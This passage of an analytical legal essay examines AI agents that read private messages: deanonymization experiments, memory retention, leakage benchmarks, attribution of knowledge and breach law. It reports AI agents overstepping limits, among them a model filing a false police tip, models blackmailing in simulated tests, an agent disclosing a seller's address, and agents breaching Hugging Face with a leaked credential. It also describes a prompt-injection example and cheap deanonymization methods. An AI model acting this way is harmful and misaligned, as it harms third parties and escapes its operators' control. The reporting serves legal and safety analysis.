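*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the researchers knew who they were. A language model summarised each user's posts, and the researchers removed names, account handles and other direct identifiers. An agent with web search then tried to identify each person. It identified 226 of them correctly (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly gave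 no answer for the rest. Each profile cost $1 to $4.

The researchers accept that most pseudonymous accounts would be harder to identify than those of people who link a forum account to LinkedIn, who are not trying very hard to hide. They also tried the agent on partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published. The agent named 11 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research. The researchers judged that 9 of these identifications were right but could not fully verify them.

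Another of their experiments shows more clearly what the model's reasoning adds. The task was to match Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles while keeping 99% of the claimed matches correct. An older statistical method found 0.1% of the true matches, and comparing embeddings of the profiles found 4.4%. When a language model also reasoned about the most promising candidates, the figure rose to 45.1%. On a harder task, linking Reddit users across film forums, the method found only 2.8%.

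A skilled investigator would recognise the same clues, and Lermen and colleagues do not think the models necessarily do better, but the models make the work cheap. A company that relied on *EDPS v SRB* to treat coded mail as no longer personal data would have a weaker case if its agent could identify a writer for a few dollars.

Inference doesn't require an agent, however. *Hidden Signals in Language* (2026) found that relatively simple models could infer sensitive traits from Reddit comments. But someone normally has to train such a model to detect a particular trait, and a regulator can ask them why. An agent needs no such training, so it may infer traits that nobody set out to learn.

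### Retention

A filter can leave almost nothing behind. GCHQ's strong selectors, for example, immediately discarded any message that didn't match. But older software can also keep records, as the plaintiffs in the Gmail case alleged Google's scanners did by building lasting profiles. An agent's notes differ mainly because they are in ordinary language, so the next person or program can use them.

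Deleting the messages does not delete the conclusions in an agent's notes. *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes work by Wang and colleagues, who recovered private information from an agent's memory just by querying the agent. Pan and colleagues examined the skills an agent learns from earlier tasks, which can also retain sensitive information from those tasks.

Consumers have little control over what an agent keeps. OpenAI's personal agents, called dots, can share memory with ChatGPT. According to *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, an Associated Press report, a user can turn the sharing off, but this does not automatically delete what the agent has already received. Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, told the agency that there is "no taking back" data an agent has seen. That is a fair claim for someone who has to trust a supplier to delete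 transcripts and memory files, but too strong for an organisation that controls its own.

### Acting on what it reads

A spam filter acts on what it processes, but only in ways its designers chose, whereas an agent with a web browser can do things its operator never considered.

In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the company had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page described an unsolved killing and had a form for tips, which the model filled in. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description of anyone.

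Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police didn't know about the tip until Anthropic notified them in October. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) says that this and similar cases had minimal real-world impact. The company has turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring works.

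The web page was public, so the model did not intrude on anyone's correspondence by reading it. But the model turned what it read into a false witness statement in police records, and no person approved the statement. A keyword filter could at most have flagged the page. The incident also shows a weakness in Anthropic's instructions, which listed what the model must not do and left something out. A filter's designers instead list what the filter may do.

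Agents can also use private information against the person it concerns. In a simulated test from 2025, a Claude model with access to a company's email found evidence of an affair and used it for blackmail. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports blackmail in up to 96% of the relevant scenarios. The Jerusalem Post reports that Claude models from Haiku 4.5 onwards no longer blackmailed people in tests. But Haiku 4.5 is also the model that sent the false tip, so training away one harmful use of information evidently doesn't prevent every other misuse.

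### Disclosing information to others

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, let Meta's new personal agent, Muse, handle the sale of a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace as an experiment. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) reports that within a day, Muse accepted an offer, agreed to a pickup and gave the buyer Robb's home address when he asked for it. The buyer arrived late at night, and Muse messaged him "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account, though Robb knew nothing about the deal or the visit.

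Meta later told Robb that Muse had shared the address because of permissions he had granted. The Associated Press report says he had chosen "always allow" when he connected Muse to his Marketplace profile, and had put his pickup address in a template for replying to buyers. He had assumed that the agent would still check with him first. But permissions don't explain why, for another item, Muse suggested to a buyer that Robb would take $100 less than the minimum he had set. Meta acknowledged that this was an error.

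More frequent approval requests might have helped, but people tend to stop reading them. Techlicious cites Anthropic's figure that users of its programming tool, Claude Code, approved 93% of permission prompts.

Researchers who measure this kind of disclosure usually rely on *contextual integrity*, an idea Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. It holds that passing on information is acceptable if it fits the norms of the setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of a patient's records, which may properly go to a doctor but not to a bank's loan officer. An agent therefore has to judge who is asking and why, as well as whether the information is secret.

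Agents are often bad at withholding personal data they shouldn't disclose. *Capable but Careless* (Goel and Gurevych, 2026) tested 15 agents that operate computer applications much as a person would and can access personal data spread across them. Twelve of the agents disclosed something inappropriate in more than half of the scenarios. This was a stress test, and its scenarios came from a search that used three other agents, so the rates don't show how often agents leak data in everyday use.

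*CI-Work* (2026) tested agents on workplace tasks that required them to pass on some information and withhold other information. Violation rates ranged from 15.8% for DeepSeek-R1 to 50.87% for Grok-3. Both models are now old, and another model, GPT-5.2, wrote the scenarios and judged the results. Newer models still make such mistakes. In one example from *AgentCIScope* (2026), which covers agents that use Gmail and Google Docs, a personnel officer asked GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, to send an update about a job candidate, and the model violated contextual integrity.

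*AgentCIScope* also found that running each task five times raised the leakage rate by 4 to 19 percentage points. A keyword filter gives the same result on every run, but an agent that withholds information in one run may disclose it in the next, so a single successful test is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

The studies seem to disagree about whether an agent has to leak information to be useful. In *CI-Work*, agents that passed on more of the necessary information also tended to leak more, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. *Capable but Careless* also found some of its most useful agents among the leakiest, but several mitigations that required no retraining reduced leakage by 33 to 36 percentage points and raised usefulness by 16 to 23. The link between usefulness and leakage therefore probably reflects how people currently build and instruct agents more than any fixed trade-off.

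All of this can happen without an attacker, but an outsider can also try to manipulate an agent by planting instructions in the material it reads, a technique called prompt injection. For example, an email might contain an instruction for any AI system that opens it to forward the last ten invoices to a certain address. An agent might follow that instruction, whereas a keyword filter might miss the email but has no ability to carry out what it says. In systems with several agents, one agent may also pass private data to another before any person sees it.

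### The case for confined machine review

An agent that leaks data when it can write to strangers might expose very little if it can't write to anyone. Suppose a company has to search the 100,000 messages for fraud. Human reviewers might recognise a neighbour's name and would remember some of what they read. An agent with no outgoing tools could read everything, return the reference numbers of 12 messages and discard the rest.

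A narrow output, such as a list of 12 messages chosen from 100,000, can convey only a little information. There are about 10⁵¹ ways to choose the 12, so the list can hold at most about 170 bits, or roughly 21 characters of plain text. A one-page summary can hold more than a hundred times as much. A narrow output also limits what a planted instruction could extract.

But the number of bits in an answer doesn't measure how sensitive it is. An employer can learn from one bit whether someone is pregnant. Combined, the answers to twenty yes-or-no questions can pick out one person from a million. An organisation that relied on this argument would therefore have to fix the question and the form of the answer before the search, and get new authority to ask anything else.

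It would also have to show that the agent had no other way to send information out. Muse already runs on a dedicated virtual machine, a separate computer simulated in software, in Meta's cloud, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). This can keep one user's data away from another's, but it didn't help Robb, because the agent could still message the buyer. For agents that need to communicate, *PrivacyFlow* (2026) proposes checking where information would go while the agent is planning, before it acts. An agent that only reviews an archive doesn't need to communicate, so removing its tools for doing so is simpler and easier for an outsider to verify.

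It is harder to prove that an agent has forgotten the data, because the operator's transcripts and the supplier's logs can outlast the context window. Convincing proof would cover every copy and include an attempt to recover the data, for instance by querying the agent as Wang and colleagues did.

The organisation would also need to measure the agent's error rates over repeated runs on similar messages. If the agent raised enough false alarms, it could expose more messages than a small, careful team that read only a sample.

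Deletion can harm anyone the agent wrongly accuses, since it may destroy the evidence of how the mistake happened. One compromise is to delete the text of the messages the agent did not select, but keep the ones it did, along with a record of the question, the agent's tool calls and its output. A person would have to read the selected messages before anyone faced consequences.

None of the leakage studies tested an agent confined in this way. Most gave agents a task that involved sending information to someone, so their results can't refute the case for confined review. That case also has little direct evidence behind it, and though it is a plausible engineering argument, each organisation would have to prove it for its own system.

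### What configuration can change

An operator can't switch off interpretation, because a model has to process what an email means to judge whether it is about fraud. If the operator tells the model to ignore the writer's health or debts, it is difficult to verify that it did. Interpretation and inference weaken the claim that data has no effect until a human sees it, because they let someone easily use an archive that was once too large to understand. If no data or results remain after the search, though, the people who wrote the messages may never feel any effect.

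Whether an agent retains data and can act on it depends mostly on how it is configured. In the running example, the three people are on the watch list because someone gave the agent permission to write to it. Adding them was affirmative use in the surveillance court's sense, and the organisation could have prevented it by withholding that permission. The agent kept notes on the other 385 because it had a memory file and was instructed, or at least allowed, to use it.

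An operator can only partly control what an agent discloses. Permissions limit the damage an agent can do without improving its judgement. Removing its access to email stops it from emailing anyone, but an agent with access may still misjudge what to send, as Muse did with the price.

For the 99,600 messages without notes, "inert" is nearly accurate if the agent had no outgoing tools and every transcript is gone. It is much less accurate if the organisation kept the transcripts, because the agent could search them again for something else.

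## When a machine's reading is credited to a person

Even if an agent leaks nothing, its reading can have legal consequences for the organisation that runs it. Suppose one of the 100,000 messages in the fraud search describes a crime. A court may have to decide whether the organisation knew about the crime once its agent had read the message. Or suppose a regulation requires someone to check the messages, and the organisation wants the agent's reading to count. Both cases are about *attribution*, which means treating a machine's reading or findings as the knowledge or actions of the person or organisation that runs it.

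### How a company comes to know something

A company knows things mainly through the people who work for it. In American agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, the principal, under the principal's control. Calling software an "AI agent" does not imply this relationship. Courts *impute* an agent's knowledge to the principal, meaning they treat the principal as knowing it too. Under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's summary of the case law, imputation covers facts that the agent knows or has reason to know, if they are "material to the agent's duties to the principal".

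If a warehouse manager learns that the company's heaters catch fire, the law treats the company as knowing it, even if the manager tells nobody. The same rule probably doesn't apply to a gardener at head office who overhears it. Trans-Lex's *Attribution of knowledge to principal* (2020), a commentary on international commercial law, explains that without the rule, a principal could plead ignorance of things its agent knew.

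Under the usual American rule, software can't be a legal agent. Kleinberger (2011), a textbook on agency law, states that a machine or program "cannot be an agent, even when serving an intermediary function". Agency requires both sides to consent, and a program can't consent. The Restatement treats programs as instruments of the people who use them.

Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, defend this rule for systems built on language models. They think developers can learn from agency law, for example by training AI agents to put the user's interests first. But they warn that treating software as a legal agent could lead to software with its own rights and to companies escaping liability. Air Canada tried to avoid liability in a similar way after its chatbot wrongly promised a customer a discount. It suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible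 for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024. Kolt (2026) finds agency law useful for identifying problems with AI agents, but doubts that its usual remedies, such as incentives and monitoring, will work on software that decides very quickly and in ways that are hard to interpret.

If software is treated as an instrument, a company can't blame its chatbot, but may find it easier to plead ignorance. When a human clerk reads a message, the clerk's knowledge counts as the employer's. An instrument has no knowledge, so a company that replaces the clerk with an AI agent could argue that nobody there knew what the message said.

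### Chopra and White's argument

The philosopher Samir Chopra and the lawyer Laurence White proposed closing this gap long before language models could read email. Chopra and White (2005), in *Attribution of Knowledge to Artificial Agents and Their Principals*, treat knowledge as a practical matter of what a system can do with information. Chopra (2012), in *Artificial Agents and Knowledge as Tractably Accessible, Usable Information*, gives their four conditions for saying that an artificial agent knows a fact:

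1. The fact is true.
2. The agent has ready access to it.
3. The agent can use it to do its job.
4. The agent obtained it by a reliable process, not by accident.

On this account, Amazon's website knows a customer's address because the address is correct, the site can quickly find it in a database and uses it to send books, and working software put it there. If finding the address required an impossibly long computation, the site wouldn't know it.

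The second step is to attribute this knowledge to the company. Chopra and White would do this by treating the software as the company's legal agent, an approach that Desai and Riedl reject. In *Artificial Agents, Knowledge Attribution, and Privacy Violations*, Chopra (2012) says that companies and governments hide behind an "automation screen" when they claim that only programs saw someone's data. His examples are Google's defence of Gmail scanning and the US government's reply to complaints in 1995 about its monitoring of messages on Harvard University's network. In *Privacy and Artificial Agents, or, Is Google Reading My Email?*, Chopra and White focus on what the software is "both able and empowered to do" with the information, and consider it irrelevant that only software had access.

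In the fraud search, the agent's notes on 400 messages satisfy the second and third conditions, since the agent can load and use them. The other 99,600 messages satisfy the second condition only while they are in the context window, or afterwards if the agent can search its transcripts. So an operator's retention settings could determine how much the organisation knows. That seems odd, though organisations also lose knowledge when people forget things or files go missing.

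The first condition causes more trouble. If the agent wrongly notes that an employee committed fraud, the organisation doesn't know that the employee did so, because it isn't true. But the organisation can't tell which notes are true until someone investigates, and many legal duties are meant to make it investigate. For those duties, it would be better to impute the agent's *suspicion*, meaning its report of signs of fraud.

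Imputation could also go too far. A chatbot processes everything its users type, so its maker might count as knowing every confession and medical complaint from hundreds of millions of people. The Restatement's requirement that a fact be material to the agent's duties would help limit this. A model that helps with homework resembles the gardener, while software a company runs to detect threats is more like the warehouse manager.

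### When a duty depends on actual knowledge

Some duties apply if an organisation "should have known" something. An American employer, for instance, can be liable for harassment between colleagues if it knew or should have known about it and did not act. A court could find that a careful employer would have read its AI agent's notes, so the court may not need to decide whether the agent knew anything. Whether the agent's reading is credited to the organisation matters more when a duty begins only with *actual* knowledge.

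US law requires an online provider to report apparent child sexual abuse material to NCMEC only once the provider has actual knowledge of it. A provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can face a large fine. The statute, section 2258A of the federal criminal code, does not specify when an automated match amounts to actual knowledge.

A match with a known image is good evidence of what a file contains, because someone has already looked at an identical file. An AI classifier's flag on a new image is a prediction that may be wrong. It would be reasonable to treat a match as knowledge and a prediction as a reason for a person to look. Providers report many files that no employee has opened, and they can state on NCMEC's form whether anyone viewed the file. If a match counts as the provider having seen the file for this purpose, prosecutors may argue that it also allows police to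 open the file without a warrant.

Several lawsuits now concern what an AI company knew about a dangerous user. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, reports that OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier for "gun violence activity and planning", according to one of the complaints. The plaintiffs say staff then reviewed the conversations and recommended telling the police. According to allegations reported by Courthouse News, about a dozen employees saw a serious risk, but the company's leaders rejected the recommendation. OpenAI closed the account without alerting the police, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised for not alerting them. The company denies that public relations influenced the decision.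 Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*, reports that it filed dozens of motions to dismiss the cases.

Since people reviewed that flag, the plaintiffs can rely on what employees knew. The shooter's second account is a harder case. OpenAI says it was not aware of this account until after the shooting, although its model had been answering messages from it. On the broadest theory of imputation, OpenAI knew the contents of those messages. But it might still not have known that they came from the person it had banned, because its software would have had to link the two accounts separately.

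The conversations may soon be public. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered their release on 8 December, except for material about weapons and explosives. OpenAI had asked her to seal them, citing Canadian privacy law and the Stored Communications Act, but she found that it had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT. OpenAI's request was consistent with having read some of the conversations itself, because a person can have privacy from the public without having it from the company.

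A suit against Google comes closer to testing what a company knows from software alone. Jonathan Gavalas, a Florida man, died by suicide after long conversations with Google's chatbot, Gemini. According to the Miami Herald, his father alleges in the suit that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. The family's lawyer told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether the most alarming conversations reached Google's human reviewers. The flags may not have shown that Gavalas was in danger, since his father also alleges that Gemini's self-harm detection did not activate. Google says Gemini referred him to a crisis hotline many times.

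In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A company could support such an argument by saying that the messages did not reveal the plan, which would be a good answer even if the law treated the company as knowing everything its model had processed. It could also say that no employee had read the messages, but that answer would fail if the law imputed the model's reading to the company.

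### What each rule encourages

If every automated flag gave a company actual knowledge, a company that looked for dangerous material would take on duties that a less careful competitor avoided. Two American cases from the 1990s created a similar incentive not to look, although they concerned publishing rather than imputed knowledge. In 1995 a New York court held that the online service Prodigy could be liable as the publisher of a user's post, partly because it screened its message boards with software and staff. CompuServe, which did not screen its forums, had escaped liability four years earlier. Congress reversed the Prodigy result in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act.

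Crediting a machine's reading to a person could also make companies report too much. A provider that feared liability for missing a threat might send the police everything its system flagged, including jokes and scenes from novels, and innocent users would lose privacy.

But if the law never imputed a machine's reading to a person, a company could run an accurate detector, arrange for nobody to read its alerts, and use it to protect the company's own servers while claiming to know nothing about users in danger. The doctrine of wilful blindness covers some of these cases. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court held that people count as knowing a fact if they believe there is a high probability that it exists and deliberately avoid confirming it. But someone at the company must have had that belief, so a manager who never learned what the detector could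 find might not count as knowing.

A narrower rule could reduce both problems. The law could treat an organisation as knowing what its software found only if the organisation deployed the software to look for that kind of thing and the software recorded it. A person would also get a reasonable time to check the finding. In the fraud search, the organisation would then have notice of the suspected fraud in the agent's notes, but it wouldn't be treated as knowing about a harassment complaint in a message the agent passed over. The rule would still discourage scanning somewhat, so lawmakers might combine it with protection for companies that search in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, for example, an online service doesn't lose its protection from liability merely because it voluntarily looks for illegal content, though it must still act once it actually knows about the content.

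### When the law requires a person to check

Review duties raise the reverse issue, because an organisation may want its agent's reading to count as a person's. EU law often doesn't allow this. In *Ligue des droits humains* (2022), a Belgian human rights group challenged the system for checking airline passengers' booking data. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the underlying directive but interpreted it strictly, including its rule on human review of matches.

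According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the review is meant to catch discriminatory results as well as false matches. Officers must document their checks, and their conclusion prevails if they disagree with the software. An officer who could only confirm matches would therefore not be carrying out the review the Court described.

The Court also ruled out some kinds of AI at the earlier, automated stage. According to *A Directive altered beyond recognition*, it prohibited self-learning systems that can change their assessment criteria, or the weight given to each, without human intervention or review. The Court was concerned that nobody might be able to explain why such a program had produced a match, and that a passenger would then be unable to challenge the match effectively in court. An AI agent whose model stays fixed during use may not be "self-learning" in the Court's sense. But if it writes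 notes about what looks suspicious and uses them to assess later passengers, its criteria are changing in practice. With or without such notes, nobody may be able to explain why the agent produced a match.

Article 22 of the GDPR applies much more widely. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that the law authorises, usually with safeguards such as a right to human intervention.

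An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends. The Court of Justice limited a related tactic in *SCHUFA Holding* (2023). A German woman was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave a bank a score predicting whether she would repay. SCHUFA said that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that she might not otherwise have Article 22's protection against either company, because SCHUFA would not have made the decision and the bank might not be able to explain the score.

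This reasoning could apply to the watch list if a private company ran the fraud search. Suppose a bank clerk sees one of the three names and refuses to open an account. If the clerk relied heavily on the list, a court could treat the agent's entry, not the clerk's refusal, as the decision. (EU rules on police data similarly restrict automated decisions.) The company would need a meaningful check before adding the name, rather than relying on the clerk, who can't see the underlying message.

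Uber deactivated some drivers' accounts after software detected signs of fraud. It said its staff had reviewed the cases, but in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal rejected this review as not much more than symbolic. In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 now treats a decision as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement".

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The people responsible must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also remain aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. A second AI agent can help them but can't take their place, because the article refers to "natural persons". The article does not generally require anyone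 to check each result, but when a system uses faces or other biometric data to identify people at a distance, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a new law moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Whether the fraud agent would be high-risk depends on who used it and why. It probably would be if the police used it to profile suspects, or if a company used it to monitor how its employees behaved.

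### Whether human reviewers really review

The case for human review is weaker if people simply approve what a machine tells them. The evidence varies a good deal between settings.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on a system that the American health insurer Cigna used to find claims whose treatment did not match the diagnosis. Company doctors signed the denials in batches, rejecting more than 300,000 claims over two months and spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the account and said the system was meant to speed up payment for routine care. But nobody can read a medical file in 1.2 seconds, so the signatures are poor evidence that a doctor considered each case.

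Reviewers can also be misled when they look carefully. In a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists assessed mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system, some of which were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the right assessment about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were misled less often, but their accuracy still fell from about 82% to about 45%.

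Police officers reviewing facial recognition matches did somewhat better in trials by London's Metropolitan Police, which Fussey and Murray evaluated in 2019. Officers dismissed 16 of 42 matches as not credible and tried to stop the other 26 people, but lost four in the crowd. The review prevented some mistaken stops, but 14 of the 22 people they stopped had been misidentified.

Passenger data offers the best evidence for human checking. In *Ligue des droits humains*, the Court noted that officers had found at least five out of six people flagged in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. Without their review, the authorities would have received far more innocent people's names. The officers clearly weren't approving everything, though the figure does not show whether they were right about the matches they confirmed.

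A high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that review is nominal. Claude Code's users approved nearly all of its permission requests, but most of those requests may have been harmless. A better test is to include some results known to be wrong and count how many the reviewers catch. Reviewers also need enough time and access to the original material. An investigator could read the three messages behind the watch list in a few minutes, so the organisation could not excuse a superficial check by saying there were too many to read. If the investigator saw only the agent's summaries, though, extra time would do little to reveal what the agent had misunderstood.

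### Can an agent's reading be review but not seeing?

An organisation seems inconsistent if it tells its staff that nobody saw their messages but tells a regulator that it reviewed every one. Whether it is depends on the reasons it gives for the two claims.

| Does it count as seeing? | Does it count as review? | A possible reason |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | Both require a human mind |
| Yes | Yes | Both require only the ability to interpret content and act on it |
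| Yes | No | A machine can harm the people it reads about, but can't answer for its judgement |
| No | Yes | A machine can detect a problem without revealing anything else to anyone |

The last combination is sometimes sensible. An airport can use a machine to scan every suitcase for explosives, then truthfully say that it checked every bag and that nobody looked inside most of them. Both statements depend on the machine detecting only explosives and revealing nothing about the passenger's clothes or letters.

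A fraud agent is harder to defend in this way because it has to interpret the messages. If the organisation reassures staff that software doesn't understand what it reads, it can't also tell the regulator that the software understood 99,600 messages well enough to clear them. It could more carefully tell staff that no person can see the messages the agent passed over and that their text has been deleted, and tell the regulator that the agent screened all 100,000 messages before a person reviewed 12. Neither statement depends on denying that the agent understood anything. The statement to the regulator also accurately describes the agent's work as screening, and leaves the regulator to decide whether that is enough.

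People who want strict rules for both privacy and oversight say that an agent's reading intrudes but doesn't count as review. They also need a reason to treat the two differently, and they have a fairly good one. Intrusion depends on what happens to the people whose messages are read, whereas a reviewer needs competence, the authority to change the result and someone to answer to. An AI agent may have the competence, and its operator could give it the authority, but it can't lose a professional licence or face punishment for a careless decision.

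This argument would be weaker for simple detection tasks if agents made far fewer mistakes than people. Requiring human review could then lead to more fraud victims and more wrongly accused employees. Lawmakers could allow automated checks for particular tasks and make a named person responsible for the results. That would be better than letting each organisation decide that "a person" includes its software, especially when the rule exists to check that software.

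Claiming credit for review also affects what an organisation can later say it knew. Suppose message 60,000 described a bribe, the agent passed over it, and the organisation told its regulator that it had reviewed every message for fraud. If the bribe were later discovered, the organisation could still argue that the agent had made a mistake, but it would find it much harder to argue that nobody could have known.

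## Unauthorised access and data breach

In most versions of the fraud search, the organisation has a right to open the archive, and the dispute is about what its agent may do there. During 2026, AI agents also got into systems that neither they nor their operators had permission to enter. After such access, breach notification laws can require the organisation that held the data to warn regulators and the people concerned, and computer misuse laws can make the access a crime. A company whose agent entered a system without permission may want to argue that only software saw the data.

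### What counts as a breach

Under Article 4(12) of the GDPR, a personal data breach is a breach of security that leads to the destruction, loss or alteration of personal data, or to unauthorised disclosure or access. A breach can be accidental, and it can happen without anyone reading the data. For example, an employee causes a breach by mistakenly deleting the only copy of a customer list. Regulators therefore sort breaches by whether they affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of data. The AEPD's *Informe brechas junio 2026* (2026), a monthly count by Spain's data protection authority, lists 418 confidentiality breaches, 108 availability breaches and 20 integrity breaches.

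The US health privacy rules, which the Department of Health and Human Services issued under a 1996 law called HIPAA, define a breach as the "acquisition, access, use, or disclosure" of health information in a way that the rules don't permit and that compromises the information's security or privacy. In 2016 the department advised that ransomware, which encrypts files so that their owner can't open them, causes a breach when it encrypts patient records. The department reasoned that the attackers have "acquired" the records by taking control of them, whether or not they have read any.

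California's law is narrower, covering only the "unauthorized acquisition" of certain kinds of computerised personal information, such as social security numbers and medical details. A business must notify people if it reasonably believes "an unauthorized person" has acquired their unencrypted information. An agent that opens a record and keeps nothing has accessed it but may not have acquired it. Arguing that software isn't a person probably wouldn't help the agent's operator, since the operator itself could count as acquiring the data, as with wiretapping. New York's law also covered only acquisition until 2019, when legislators added access. The signs of access it lists include evidence that someone viewed, used or altered the information.

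Australia's Notifiable Data Breaches scheme covers unauthorised access to personal information, unauthorised disclosure, and some losses. According to the *Statement on MediSecure data breach* (2024) from the OAIC, the country's privacy regulator, organisations under the Privacy Act must notify the people affected. The duty applies only if a reasonable person would expect the breach to cause someone serious harm. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, tells the public that a breach happens when "an unauthorised party accesses an organisation's data", and that such access can lead to exposure and theft.

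| Law | Events it covers | Can an agent cause them with no person looking? | When low risk removes the duty to notify |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure, access | Yes | The regulator needs no notice if a risk to people is unlikely; the people themselves need it only if the risk is high |
| HIPAA rules | Acquisition, access, use, disclosure | Yes | The organisation shows a low probability that anyone has compromised the information |
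| California | Acquisition | Probably, if the agent keeps a copy; doubtful if it keeps nothing | No general exemption |
| Australia | Access, disclosure, some losses | Yes | Serious harm is unlikely |

"Disclosure" is the hardest term to apply to an agent working alone, because it implies that someone receives the information. The GDPR defines a recipient as a person, company, public authority or other body. An agent can disclose data, but when data goes to an agent, the recipient is whoever runs the agent.

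### Access in computer misuse law

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a number plate in a police database. His job gave him access to the database, but his department's policy banned private use. Prosecutors charged him under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which punishes anyone who obtains information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or exceeding their authorised access.

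In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Van Buren. Justice Barrett wrote that access, in computing, means entering a system or a part of it, such as a file, folder or database. People exceed their authorised access when they enter a part that is off limits to them, but not when they enter a permitted part for a bad reason. She called this test a "gates-up-or-down inquiry". The Court left open whether a written policy can put part of a system off limits or only a technical barrier can.

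This definition doesn't require anyone to read the data. If an operator gives its agent a login for a whole mailbox and tells it to look only at invoices, an agent that also reads family letters has probably not exceeded its access under *Van Buren*. An agent that finds and uses someone else's password has gained access without authorisation, even if it opens nothing afterwards. Prosecutors must also show that the defendant obtained information. A Senate committee wrote in 1986 that merely observing data would be enough. Copying a database without opening it should also be enough.

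Under section 17 of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, people secure access to data if they make a computer alter, erase, copy, move or use it, or output it "whether by having it displayed or in any other manner". Putting the data on a screen is therefore only one way of securing access. People commit the basic offence, in section 1, if they make a computer perform any function with the intention of getting access that they know is unauthorised, even if they don't succeed.

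British courts also treat permission more narrowly than *Van Buren* does. In 1999 the House of Lords considered the case of an American Express employee who had opened customer accounts she was not assigned and passed on the details for use in fraud. The Lords held that permission to see some data does not cover other data of the same kind. An agent whose task covers ten mailboxes might therefore lack authority to open an eleventh, even if its login works there.

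### Whose intent counts

Both offences require a person who intends the access. When a criminal sends an agent to break into a company, the criminal has the intention and the agent is a tool. The offences are harder to apply when an agent breaks in without anyone asking it to.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had asked the models to solve hacking problems inside an isolated environment, not to attack another company. OpenAI (2026) wrote that the models were "hyperfocused on finding a solution" to the test. In the same month, Forlini (2026) suggested in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that the models might not even have considered the work cheating. Privacy International raises the Computer Misuse Act in its discussion of the case.

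Later evidence makes that suggestion hard to accept for at least some of the agents. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one agent's reasoning about attacking Hugging Face with a leaked credential: "This is arguably unauthorized." Another agent wrote that it should not do unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, and paused. A different agent then posted "GO", with a six-minute deadline, on a message board the agents had improvised.

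If an employee had written these words, a prosecutor would use them as evidence of knowledge. But a prosecutor can't charge the software, and combining the agent's knowledge with the intentions of staff who hadn't read its reasoning would be a large step. Even treating the company as knowing what the agent knew wouldn't establish intention. A stronger case would rely on what staff knew. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in late May, but the leaders who handled a security incident on 5 July didn't grasp the significance of the agents' message board. Knowing that a test is leaky may show carelessness, but section 1 of the British Act doesn't punish carelessness. An operator that knowingly repeated the test with the same weaknesses would be harder to excuse.

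Breach notification law mostly avoids this problem because whether it applies depends on what happened to the data. Under the GDPR, a breach can be accidental.

### Hugging Face, July

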